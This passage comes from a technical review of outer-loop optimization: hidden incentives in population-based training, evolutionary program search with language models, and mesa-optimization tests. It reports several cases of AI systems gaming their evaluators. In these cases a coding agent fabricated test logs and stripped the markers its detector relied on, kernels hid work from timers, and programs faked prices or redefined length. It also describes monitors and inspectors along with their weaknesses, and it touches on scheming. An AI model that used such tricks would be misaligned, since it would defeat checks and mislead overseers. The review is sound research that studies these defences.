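The agent cooperates because the outer loop kept copying a number that made cooperation likely. This is not a change in the agent's objective, since the agent has no inputs or memory and doesn't predict its next reward, so it has no way to represent the future. Its behaviour can be called far-sighted only as a description of the pattern.

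The word fits the outer loop better, since it does optimize a score. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues first presented the idea at a 2019 workshop in *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, a title that places the problem in the outer loop's objective. Even so, the score in the main experiments was the reward on a single step, which the inner loop also optimized. The difference was that the inner loop treated the agent's situation as given, while the outer loop treated it as a result of the agent's own policy.

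Whether this is specification gaming depends on what counts as the specification. The agents that failed earned more reward, so the reward alone doesn't reveal a problem. The designers objected to how the agents earned it. Krueger and colleagues conclude that the choice of learning algorithm is part of the specification, because it limits how a learner can raise its score. On that reading, adding an outer loop changed the specification even though the reward stayed the same.

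### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues next tried a less abstract setting, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step one user visits, the recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on something. Users of that type then become more or less loyal to the site, depending on how interested they are in the top article, and their interest in that kind of article grows. Over time, the user base shifts towards types that like what they see, while each type becomes more interested in what the site shows it.

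The recommender was a small network with 100 hidden units, trained to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without population-based training, and used the same random seeds for both. Every ten steps, the outer loop ranked the learners by accuracy and copied weights, without tuning any settings.

With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, both kinds of drift happened faster, and users' tastes changed more in total. The user base typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. These results held as long as the initial mix of users was roughly even and loyalty changed faster than tastes.

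A recommender that learns faster could cause more drift just because it shows people what they like sooner, so Krueger and colleagues compared drift at equal accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, learners in the population-based runs caused less drift than the others, and above 60% they caused more. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

This comparison doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because drift itself raises accuracy. Testing the finished recommenders on fresh copies of the original user population could help separate them. The recommenders should keep their advantage there if the outer loop had only produced better predictors, but lose much of it if they had gained by changing the users. The simulation also has drift built in, so it can show that an outer loop increases drift but not how much drift occurs on real sites.

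### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a fix called context swapping, which runs $N$ learners in $N$ copies of the environment and moves every learner to another copy after each step. If $N$ is greater than the number of steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to the same copy before the next round. A learner that cooperates still gives up a reward of 1/2, but the benefit of 1 goes to the next learner in that copy. Because selection depends on relative scores, cooperating now helps a rival.

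In both small tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. It also stopped Q-learning from cooperating in every run, since an agent's last action no longer determined the state it faced. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Krueger and colleagues don't explain this, but a small population may soon consist mostly of copies of the same agent, in which case the benefit would often go to a copy and selection would have few differences to act on.

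In the recommender, context swapping had no significant effect on the rate or amount of drift under population-based training. It mainly slowed learning in the runs without population-based training. Krueger and colleagues consider context swapping unsuitable here because the copies of the environment become different over time, and a good prediction for one user population can be wrong for another. In the prisoner's dilemma, the copies always have the same rules, so a learner can move between them without any disadvantage.

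The failure also weakens the recommender result somewhat. With 20 learners and an interval of 10, swapping should have prevented any learner from returning before the next selection to users it had influenced, but the extra drift remained. Either the growing differences between copies kept swapping from working, or some of the drift did not come from the incentive that swapping was meant to remove.

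Context swapping also requires many independent copies of an environment. A simulator can provide these, but a real news site has only one set of readers, and they talk to each other.

### When population-based training is too greedy

Population-based training more often has the opposite fault of being short-sighted. Jaderberg and colleagues described it as "inherently greedy" in 2017, and *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) measured how much this can harm performance. Dalibard and Jaderberg used population-based training to tune the learning rate for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 50 learners and selection every 2,400 steps. The outer loop lowered the learning rate from the start, another case of short-horizon bias.

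They then trained new networks from scratch with the schedules it had found. These reached 71.7% test accuracy on average, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule whose overall scale came from random search.

Their fix, FIRE PBT, divides the population into groups. One group works as before. Networks in the other groups are scored on how fast they improve when a separate worker continues training them with the settings of the group below. A network that still has a high learning rate may be less accurate now but improve quickly once the rate drops, and this score rewards that. FIRE PBT's schedules reached 76.5%. The method assumes that, of two equally good networks with similar settings, the one improving faster will finish better.

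*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) avoids this assumption by letting some learners train longer before selection. It uses four groups of eight learners, with selection every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. Learners in faster groups can copy both weights and settings from slower groups, but slower groups take only weights from faster ones, so a learning rate that has fallen too early does not spread to them.

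The table compares this method with random search and ordinary population-based training on simulated robots. Each method used 32 learners, and the ordinary version selected among its learners every million steps. Higher rewards are better.

| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | Ordinary, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion steps | Ordinary, 1 billion | Multiple frequencies, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
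| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

After 50 million steps, ordinary population-based training was ahead of random search or close to it on four of the five tasks, but after a billion steps it was behind on four. On Walker2D, its reward had barely improved, while random search's had more than doubled.

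Falling learning rates were only part of the cause. When Doulazmi and colleagues fixed all the settings and let the outer loop copy only weights, the population still did worse on some tasks than 32 learners training independently. Repeated copying had filled the population with near-identical agents, all stuck in the same mediocre way of moving.

More sophisticated ways of choosing new settings do not necessarily help. In *To be greedy, or not to be*, Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) compared five variants and found that those using Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past results, tended to be greedier than the rest. Earlier work had claimed that the returns of these Bayesian variants approach those of the best schedule, but Chebykin and colleagues show that the guarantee covers only the greedy schedule. Greediness helped on some tasks and hurt on others, so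 no variant was best overall. The interval between updates also matters a great deal. Their *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) notes that nobody had an efficient way to set it, and proposes a version that restarts during training.

The same outer loop can thus be too short-sighted for ImageNet and too far-sighted for the prisoner's dilemma. In both cases it copies whatever scores well at the time of ranking. A high learning rate improves the score only long after the ranking, so the outer loop removes high learning rates. Cooperation raises the score one step later, so the score of an agent that has been cooperating already includes the benefit. Longer intervals reduced both faults in these experiments, but that may not hold generally. If influencing users raised the score only after 1,000 steps, a longer interval would be more likely to reward it.

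### Short-sighted training as a safeguard

The hidden-incentive experiments matter most to people who want to use short-sightedness as a safety measure. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train agents to maximize the current step's reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful that step will be later. They prove that, unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, this objective gives an agent no incentive to control later states or rewards.

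In one experiment with MONA, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on held-out tests.

The proof covers only the incentives in the training objective. Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent could still carry out a multi-step scheme for other reasons. They also found that such schemes can return if the overseer's judgement depends on what happened after the action. An outer loop that copied agents according to their results would also let outcomes affect training, though they did not test one.

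Long-term effects can also enter through the score. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers recommenders that predict a long-term measure for each item, such as a user's later engagement, and always show the item with the highest prediction. Although each choice looks short-sighted, under mild assumptions the system converges to the same policy as full reinforcement learning if the company keeps retraining the predictor on the results. Its real horizon is the longest one in the measures it predicts. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, an agent that greedily maximized its total reward over the present and next steps would cooperate immediately.

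Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later. It distinguishes the episodes into which designers divide training from the period over which training actually rewards results. Designers usually assume that a system has no incentive to affect anything beyond the current episode, but the report cites both the Q-learning and the population-based results as cases where the episode and the rewarded period differ. In a deliberately unrealistic example, 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, with ordinary training along the way, and the designers keep the agent that does best in the last game. An agent could then benefit from using the first 99 games to prepare, even if the ordinary training treats each game separately.

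Short-sighted learners might also act for the future without an outer loop, though this is more speculative. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) suggests that a model trained only to predict the next word might do so if it adopted functional decision theory. Under that theory, an agent chooses as if it were deciding for every copy of its own decision procedure, including future ones. Such a model might accept a worse prediction now to make later text easier to predict, much like the learner that predicts over 0.5 in the supervised test, but it would do so by reasoning about its future.

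## Language models that rewrite algorithms and agents to raise a score

Population-based training changes its copies at random, but in a newer kind of outer loop a language model writes the changes. The model receives a program and a description of the problem, and edits the program. An evaluator runs and scores the new version, and the loop keeps the best programs and gives them back to the model to edit again.

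Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known system of this kind. Its users supply a problem statement, a simple starting program and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve cannot modify. One run can produce tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long, so nobody reads more than a few. Many researchers use OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve.

Earlier searches had no information about the test except the score. Layzell's genetic algorithm had to find a radio receiver by chance and then refine it. A language model's training data includes many test scripts, and some systems let the model open the script that will score its work. It can therefore write a complete exploit in a single edit. The search usually does not change the model's weights, so it does not train the model to look for loopholes. All the search can do is keep programs that exploit one, whether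 the model recognised the weakness or found it by accident.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied such a loop to a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. The Darwin version tests each change on a benchmark instead. An agent studies the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins an archive. Agents with high scores and few working children are more likely to be chosen as parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance.

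Over 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real Python projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the loop's own score, measured on 50 tasks, rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, while the score on the full benchmark rose only from 14.2% to 30.7%. The starting agent scored about the same on both sets, so the 50 tasks were not unusually easy. The loop probably selected agents that happened to suit those tasks, as any search does when it picks the best of many candidates on a small test.

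Most of the improvement looks genuine. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its development. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the underlying model with a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks and the original agent solved 19.0%. The changes to the agent were practical, such as editing part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, or making several attempts and choosing the best.

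The documented gaming happened in a separate experiment. When its input was very long, the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool's output without using the tool. Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, describes one such case in *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, where a log appeared to show unit tests passing although the agent had never run them. The log then became part of the agent's input, and the agent continued as if it had tested its changes.

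Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the loop to look for a way to stop agents from inventing tool results. Each new agent attempted three tasks worth up to 2 points each, and its score was the average. The first point was for not inventing tool results and the second for using real tools throughout. The agent's code put special markers in the record of every real tool call. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

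Over 150 iterations, one agent scored 1.67 with a genuine partial fix. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications, but the model still invented tool results. The detector missed these because it relied on markers in the record, which the second modification had removed.

It isn't clear that the model intended to disable the detector. It had been told not to change the markers, but it couldn't see the checking code. The edit also looks much like routine tidying, since it recorded the same information in a different format. Selection would have rewarded the edit whatever its reason. Knowing how the evaluator works does seem to matter, because Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw gaming more often when agents could read the checking code, though they give no rates. They traced the fault easily because the archive preserves every change.

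### Mathematicians' experience with AlphaEvolve

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The experiments led to several published papers, but gaming was a frequent problem. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating."

In one case, AlphaEvolve created a new type of list and redefined what its length meant. It could do this without changing the evaluation function, because measuring an object's length runs the object's own code, and here that code was part of the program being tested. Making an evaluator read-only does not protect a measurement that depends on what the tested program provides.

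Changing a score to guide the search can also make it easier to game. One mathematician wanted to slice every edge of a figure with as few flat cuts as possible, but AlphaEvolve made little progress because the score did not distinguish near misses from other failures. Partial credit for slicing most of the edges would have helped, but the mathematician warned that a 99% solution to this problem can be very different from a complete one. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge. Layzell's reward for amplitude had involved the same trade-off.

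### Schedulers that skip the work

Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, used language models to search for cheap ways of copying data between cloud services. The task, called CloudCast, scores a program by the simulated cost of its plan in dollars:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{cost}}$$

Genuine programs levelled off at a score of about 0.01, equivalent to a cost of $99. Gamed programs typically scored above 0.015, equivalent to a cost below about $66. One gamed program searched at runtime for the evaluator's functions and tried to use them to test different plans and submit the best, which would not work outside the test because there would be no evaluator.

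Sakarvadia and colleagues found these programs by reading the code, then discarded every program that scored above 0.015. This cutoff works only because the gamed programs scored far higher than the legitimate ones. It would miss a gamed program that scored 0.012 and discard a legitimate one that scored above 0.015.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, provide better evidence of how often this happens. They examined 600 runs across five tasks and three search methods, and compared each method with programs that the same model, GPT-5 mini, had written independently. The most impressive result was in scheduling database transactions, where one method's best program scored 5.06 times as high as the best independently written one. However, the search method's program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. When they required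 programs to schedule all 300, the ratio fell to 1.02.

The table shows what each evaluator accepted and in how many runs a faulty program won. The last column gives the largest change in the ratio between evolved and independent programs.

| Task | Fault the evaluator accepted | Runs with a faulty winner | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 | 5.06 to 1.02 |
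| CloudCast | False prices | 2 of 113 | 1.08 to 1.05 |
| CloudCast | No data sent | 2 of 113 | Under 0.1% |
| Serving language models | 2% of requests answered | 22 of 120 | Excluded before scoring |
| Circle packing | None found | 0 of 120 | None |
| Heilbronn triangle problem | None found | 0 of 120 | None |

The last two tasks are geometry problems whose evaluators check the submitted solution directly. Gaming also depended on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, Oved and colleagues found no faulty winners in transaction scheduling, but three CloudCast winners misreported their prices.

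Even the valid gains were often small. Each proposal from the evolutionary methods used about six times as many tokens (units of text) as an independent attempt, because the prompt included earlier programs. At equal token budgets, the evolutionary methods beat independent attempts by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. The other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, showed advantages of 23 to 28%. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained more from evolution, with an average advantage of 30% on three tasks. As in architecture search, much of an apparent improvement can disappear when the baseline gets the same budget.

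*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a similar gap in the rules of an OpenEvolve search for programs that decide which entries to keep in a language model's working memory. The evaluator did not check whether a program kept more entries than permitted. The researchers added the check, corrected the affected programs and tested them again. In a later search that also ended in gaming, they reported an earlier program instead of the final one.

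### How one gamed program spreads

A single gamed program can dominate a search because the loop usually selects high-scoring programs as parents. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, used OpenEvolve's standard settings, which divide the population into five islands of up to five programs each. The loop chooses a parent from the top fifth of an island 70% of the time. The top fifth of five programs is one program, so a gamed program with an unbeatable score becomes the parent of about 70% of new programs on its island.

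Many descendants of a program that exploits a loophole will inherit the loophole and push genuine programs out of the remaining places. The other 30% of parents, drawn from lower in the ranking, will then often exploit it too. After every 50 new programs, the loop also copies the best ones to neighbouring islands. If copies go both ways around the ring, two rounds are enough to reach all five islands.

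The loophole can also spread through the prompt. In Ishibashi and colleagues' experiments, OpenEvolve's prompts included the three highest-scoring programs and two chosen for variety. A program that exploits the loophole may therefore appear as an example of success even when the model is editing one that doesn't.

In the worst transaction-scheduling run that Oved and colleagues examined, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates had the score that exploit produced. Candidates in these searches tend to become more alike even without gaming. Sakarvadia and colleagues found that diversity fell as their searches went on, and that rejecting near-duplicates did not reliably improve the results.

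Choosing the best of several runs adds another round of selection. If a fraction $p$ of runs end with a gamed winner that outscores every genuine program, the chance that the best of $k$ runs is gamed is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Three of the 120 transaction-scheduling runs had a faulty winner, so $p$ is 2.5%. At that rate, the best of 40 runs would be gamed about 64% of the time.

### Chip programs and machine-learning tasks

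Language models also write kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics chip. Kernels whose answers pass a test are scored on speed. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to write them. In the initial version, 82 of 250 kernels did their work where the timer didn't record it, which produced a false overall speedup of 18 times. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so it can make the model more likely to propose the same trick on another problem. A program search with a fixed model can pass on the trick only through its stored programs and prompts.

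*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports a lower rate among kernels written by agents: checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%. The most common fault, in 259 of them, was calculating with less numerical precision than the task required. Another 134 interfered with the timer, 100 hid work from it, and 67 saved answers from the correctness check to reuse in the speed test. Using lower precision is a milder fault than the others because the kernel does run faster and its answers are close enough to pass.

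A model can exploit some loopholes without any insight. According to *Kevin* (2025), a flaw in a popular kernel benchmark let a new kernel reuse memory that still held the correct answer from the reference program, so a kernel that computed only part of the answer could pass. The researchers fixed this by running the new kernel before the reference program.

In machine-learning engineering tasks, a system must train a model and submit its predictions. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes systems that instead shuffled the sample submission supplied with the task and handed it in. This earned only a low reward, and it happened mostly with smaller models on difficult tasks. Ishibashi and colleagues, by contrast, saw more gaming from the stronger of two models. Both patterns are plausible, because a weak model may resort to a simple trick when it cannot do the task, while a strong one may find flaws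 in the evaluator that a weak one would miss.

### Protecting the evaluator and checking its rules

One precaution is to prevent the system from altering its evaluator. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, extended the Darwin Gödel Machine so that an agent can also rewrite the procedure it uses to improve itself. They kept the evaluation fixed, and in the main experiments they also fixed the method for selecting parent agents. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs its timing and accuracy checks in separate processes that a kernel cannot alter, and tests each kernel inside the full software it is meant for.

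Separation prevents tampering, but the redefined list and the three scheduled transactions would still have succeeded. Catching those cases requires an evaluator that checks the output itself. The best evidence for such checks comes from the geometry tasks in Oved and colleagues' study, which had no faulty winners in 240 runs. However, complete checks are easier to write for geometry than for a cloud network, so part of the difference may come from the tasks.

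AlphaEvolve's developers also look for weaknesses before a search begins. A second language model reads the problem statement, starting program and evaluator, and compares them with a list of known gaming patterns. Users can then run a short local test before starting a search that may last days. Bäuerle and colleagues report that the model's critique caught common problems, but gaming still often emerged during the search. They did not compare experiments with and without the critique, so its effect on how often gaming occurs is unknown. Users often ran a short exploratory search, saw how it went wrong and restarted with a corrected evaluator.

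### Inspecting candidates before they become parents

Ishibashi and colleagues built a system called Vesper, in which a second agent reads each program after scoring and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs that fail this inspection cannot become parents. They tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. The best result by a human is 2.634. Without inspection, the reported sums exceeded 10 billion in searches with the stronger model.

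The table compares the best valid scores from searches with and without inspection. For the searches without inspection, Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3 afterwards. Some agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts.

| Model writing the programs | Database | Programs flagged | Best valid score, with inspection | Best valid score, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
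| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that inspection improved the stronger model's results, but these figures don't support that. With inspection, the best valid score was the same in one comparison and lower in the other three. Inspection did remove the winning programs with absurd scores, but so did the simple cutoff at 3. The cutoff requires knowing roughly what answers are possible, while an inspector could also catch a gamed program with a believable score.

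The flagged share doubled when agents could read about earlier attempts, which would fit the idea that loopholes spread through shared information. But each setting had only two runs, so the differences between settings may be chance. The inspector was the weaker of the two models, and Ishibashi and colleagues do not report how many gamed programs it missed or how many good ones it rejected.

Oved and colleagues found no gaming on the same kind of circle-packing problem when the evaluator checked the solution. They used a different model, but the comparison suggests that a stricter evaluator might have made much of the inspection unnecessary.

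*Frontis-MA1* applies inspection earlier, with a language model reading each program before it runs. A program that looks gamed is not run and receives a reward of −0.5. This saves computation and discourages the model being trained from repeating the trick, whereas Vesper only removes the program from the pool of parents.

### Combining objectives by vote

A program that exploits one scoring function may do badly on another. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) had language models write scoring functions while other agents designed algorithms for 3-SAT. In this problem, an algorithm must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The search produced 414 algorithm designs and 42 scoring functions.

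Each objective ranks all the designs, and those that agree with the others get more weight. Let $\tilde\tau_i$ be the median rank correlation between objective $i$ and the rest, and let $a_i$ be its age in rounds. Before scaling so that the weights add up to one, its weight is

$$w_i = \max(\tilde\tau_i,\, 0)\cdot 0.9^{\,a_i}$$

A design's final score is the weighted average of its ranks. An objective that mostly disagrees with the others has no influence, and the influence of older objectives gradually fades. Another agent can adjust the weights directly, using its knowledge of the research goal.

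The original objective, written by an expert, used results on small problems to estimate how much work a design would need on a problem with 2,000 variables. It ranked one design second, although nobody had tested that design on more than 320 variables. The combined vote ranked that design 172nd and put a design that had solved problems with 1,810 variables first. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.961 across all designs, so a high overall correlation hid a large disagreement about a top candidate, as it can with proxy scores for architectures.

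Voting helps only when the objectives have different faults. Suppose three of five equally old objectives share a bias and the other two are sound. The correlation is 0.9 within each group and 0.1 between the groups, so the median correlation is 0.5 for each biased objective and 0.1 for each sound one. These medians give the biased group 88% of the total weight, although it makes up 60% of the objectives. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra acknowledge this risk, which is greater because all their agents used the same language model.

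The vote did not clearly produce better algorithms either. One search that used only the expert's objective found the fastest solver, with a median of 68,000 steps on problems with 1,810 variables, compared with 125,000 for the vote's top-ranked design. A second search with the same objective reached only 640 variables, while the vote reached 1,280 in one search and 1,810 in the original one. The vote may be more dependable, but there are too few runs to tell. In early trials with fewer restrictions, agents also altered the evaluation scripts and selected favourable results, and no method of combining scores would prevent this.

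### Hidden and varied tests

Hidden tests make it harder to tailor a program to particular test cases. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), which covers searches for better computer-systems algorithms, recommends varied tests and limits on which code the model may edit. In a search for ways to run jobs on cheap but unreliable cloud machines, the researchers used 30% of the test cases for feedback and the full set for the final evaluation. Performance was worse when the search used only one pattern of machine availability.

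Hiding a test does not correct a flaw in what it measures. The Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers even though it could not read the checking code. In CloudCast, the simulator calculated costs from prices that the programs supplied. Oved and colleagues got the same false costs when they reran the programs, and a hidden test with the same simulator would have been just as easy to exploit. They found the fault only by comparing the programs' networks with the real one.

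Developers often combine hidden tests with other checks. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) tests kernels on four hidden types of input. Two language models then read the code of each kernel that passes and runs faster than the reference program. *EvilGenie* (2025) compares hidden tests, language-model judges and detection of edited test files on programming problems. It concludes that the right choice depends on whether the aim is to limit the errors gaming causes or to find every instance of it.

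## How to tell whether an inner learner pursues a goal of its own

People can read the programs produced by an evolutionary search. But when an outer loop produces a neural network, its designers get a list of weights, and the network's behaviour may be consistent with several different goals, or with having no goal. Much of the debate uses terms from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019).

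Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal workings, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap has been optimized to hold water in, because a person designed it to do so, but it is not an optimizer because it does no such search.

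Training can involve two optimizers. The base optimizer is the training process, which selects networks by a base objective. If the selected network itself searches for good outputs, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses to judge those outputs is its mesa-objective. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".) In the systems described so far, the outer loop is the base optimizer and the meta-objective is the base objective.

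Designers then face two problems. The outer alignment problem is to make the base objective match what they want, and the inner alignment problem is to make the mesa-objective match the base objective. The engineer who scores the learner over 100 steps but wants a good result after 100,000 has an outer alignment problem, regardless of how the learner works internally.

### Why training might produce a mesa-optimizer

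Hubinger and colleagues' main argument is that search copes well with variety. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of possible policies. Suppose the base optimizer has $P$ bits to spend and the learner will meet $N$ situations, each needing its own policy. Building a learner that can do $x$ bits of search when it runs costs $f(x)$. The base optimizer spreads the rest over the $N$ situations, so each one gets

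$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Giving every situation one more bit of tuning takes $N$ bits when there are $N$ situations. Giving the learner one more bit of search takes the same number of bits however many situations there are, so search becomes the better use of bits as $N$ grows. Suppose, for illustration, that $x$ bits of search take $f(x) = x^2$ bits to supply and that 10,000 bits are available. The best $x$ is then $N/2$ until search uses all the available bits. For 10 situations, search supplies 5 of the roughly 1,000 bits that each situation gets. For 100 situations it supplies 50 of 125, and for 200 or more it supplies all of them. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions.

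"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that search can be a compact solution. A general method for solving mazes takes less space to write down than a list of every turn in one long maze, so a base optimizer that favours simple networks might find the method. Memory should also make search more likely, because it lets a network build on earlier calculations. However, a penalty on computing time favours ready-made rules over search, and gradient descent may never reach a planner if a partly formed one doesn't improve performance.

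Meta-learning trains one learner on many tasks and often gives it a memory, both of which favour search. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues thought the closest existing thing to a mesa-optimizer was a network trained by reinforcement learning to adapt to new tasks without changing its weights. A commenter on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* objects that it is "extremely basic RL theory" for a policy to depend on its past observations. Adaptation alone is therefore weak evidence of search. The smallest learned optimizers also have little capacity to implement a planner.

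### Two meanings of "learned optimizer"

VeLO and Celo2 are learned optimizers because their designers set out to learn an update rule. Hubinger and colleagues call this meta-optimization and exclude it from their subject. They use "learned optimization" to describe a network that ends up searching because searching helps with some other task.

The two meanings are easy to confuse, but they require different evidence. VeLO receives the gradient of a loss that the user chooses, so following that gradient is no more a sign of a separate goal in VeLO than in Adam. A learned update rule would show signs of its own goal if it consistently departed from the supplied gradient to bring about some other result.

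Joar Skalse, one of Hubinger's co-authors, draws a related distinction in *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019). The word can mean a program that solves an optimization problem, such as solving equations or satisfying logical conditions, or it can mean something that steers its surroundings towards certain outcomes, as people do. A system can be either without being the other. Skalse notes that a simple reinforcement learner with a table of values steers its environment but runs no internal search. Some writers think Hubinger et al.'s 2019 definition is too narrow for this reason. *Selection vs Control* points out that the definition covers optimizers that select among candidates but not those that control a process, and questions that choice.

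### A test procedure

The first step is to score the learner on the meta-objective as written and on the intended objective. If it does badly on both, the search may have failed or the learner may have broken down. If it does well only on the written objective, the outer loop has gamed its score, but this doesn't yet show whether the learner has a goal.

Next, the tester changes the conditions and checks whether the learner just gets worse or competently does something else. Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the system behaved well in training, visibly keeps its skills, and now performs some non-trivial task almost perfectly. In one of their examples, they prompted the language model Gopher with ten worked sums, each containing two unknown values that it had to ask the user for. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and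 then answered correctly. Its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

The system must also still be capable of the intended task. Shah and colleagues' provisional test is whether a little extra training or a better prompt gets the system to do the task sooner than training from scratch would. Without this condition, any broken system that behaved in an orderly way would count as pursuing a goal of its own.

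Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put the same idea in terms of probability. They compare two explanations of a record of behaviour, $\tau$. In one, an agent is pursuing some reward function $R$. In the other, a "device" is following some fixed policy $d$:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

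The weights $\eta$ are the prior plausibility of each reward or policy. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the intended reward is low in the new conditions and the agent explanation is, on average, the more probable one. The answer depends heavily on $\eta$ because any behaviour maximizes some reward, such as one point for doing exactly what the system did. Contrived rewards therefore need to start with very little weight. Langosco and colleagues calculated the two probabilities explicitly only for a small grid world.

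The third step is to swap the target the learner receives. If the learner pursues the new target, it was taking its target from the input, as when VeLO took smaller steps after researchers gave it the validation loss. If it keeps pursuing the old one, it may have stored that target in its weights. It may also have learned to ignore an input that never changed in training, so the tester should check whether brief retraining makes it use the input.

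Finally, the tester looks inside the learner for a representation of a target. A signal that tracks some quantity is weak evidence, because networks represent many things they don't aim for. It is much stronger evidence if altering the signal changes the learner's choices to match. The definition determines what to look for. Hubinger and colleagues require a search and an explicit objective, while *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* also counts implicit representations that play the same role.

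Even an explicit objective may not predict what a system will do. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, imagine a hospital planner that prompts a language model for many plans, uses a classifier to estimate each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They argue that generating more plans would lead the planner to ones that fool the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than to cunning ways of preventing lawsuits.

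### Working through a short-sighted tuner

The two-weight problem from the discussion of short-horizon bias can show what these tests add. Suppose an outer loop trains a small network, the tuner, to set the learning rate at every step. The tuner receives the curvature, average squared error and noise of each weight, and two numbers saying how much each weight counts towards the loss. The score is the loss after 10 steps, but the designers want a low loss after 300. Consider three tuners the outer loop might find:

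- The replayer goes through a fixed list of rates, whatever its inputs.
- The loss-follower picks the rate that most reduces the supplied loss at the next step.
- The damper picks the rate that most reduces the steep weight's error and ignores the flat weight.

All three beat the patient schedule after 10 steps, but after 300 steps their losses are between 0.42 and 0.45, while the patient schedule's loss is 0.05. Scoring them on both objectives shows the same gaming each time. The table lists the first two learning rates each tuner would choose under various conditions.

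| Condition | Replayer | Loss-follower | Damper |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in meta-training | 0.50, 0.34 | 0.50, 0.34 | 0.50, 0.33 |
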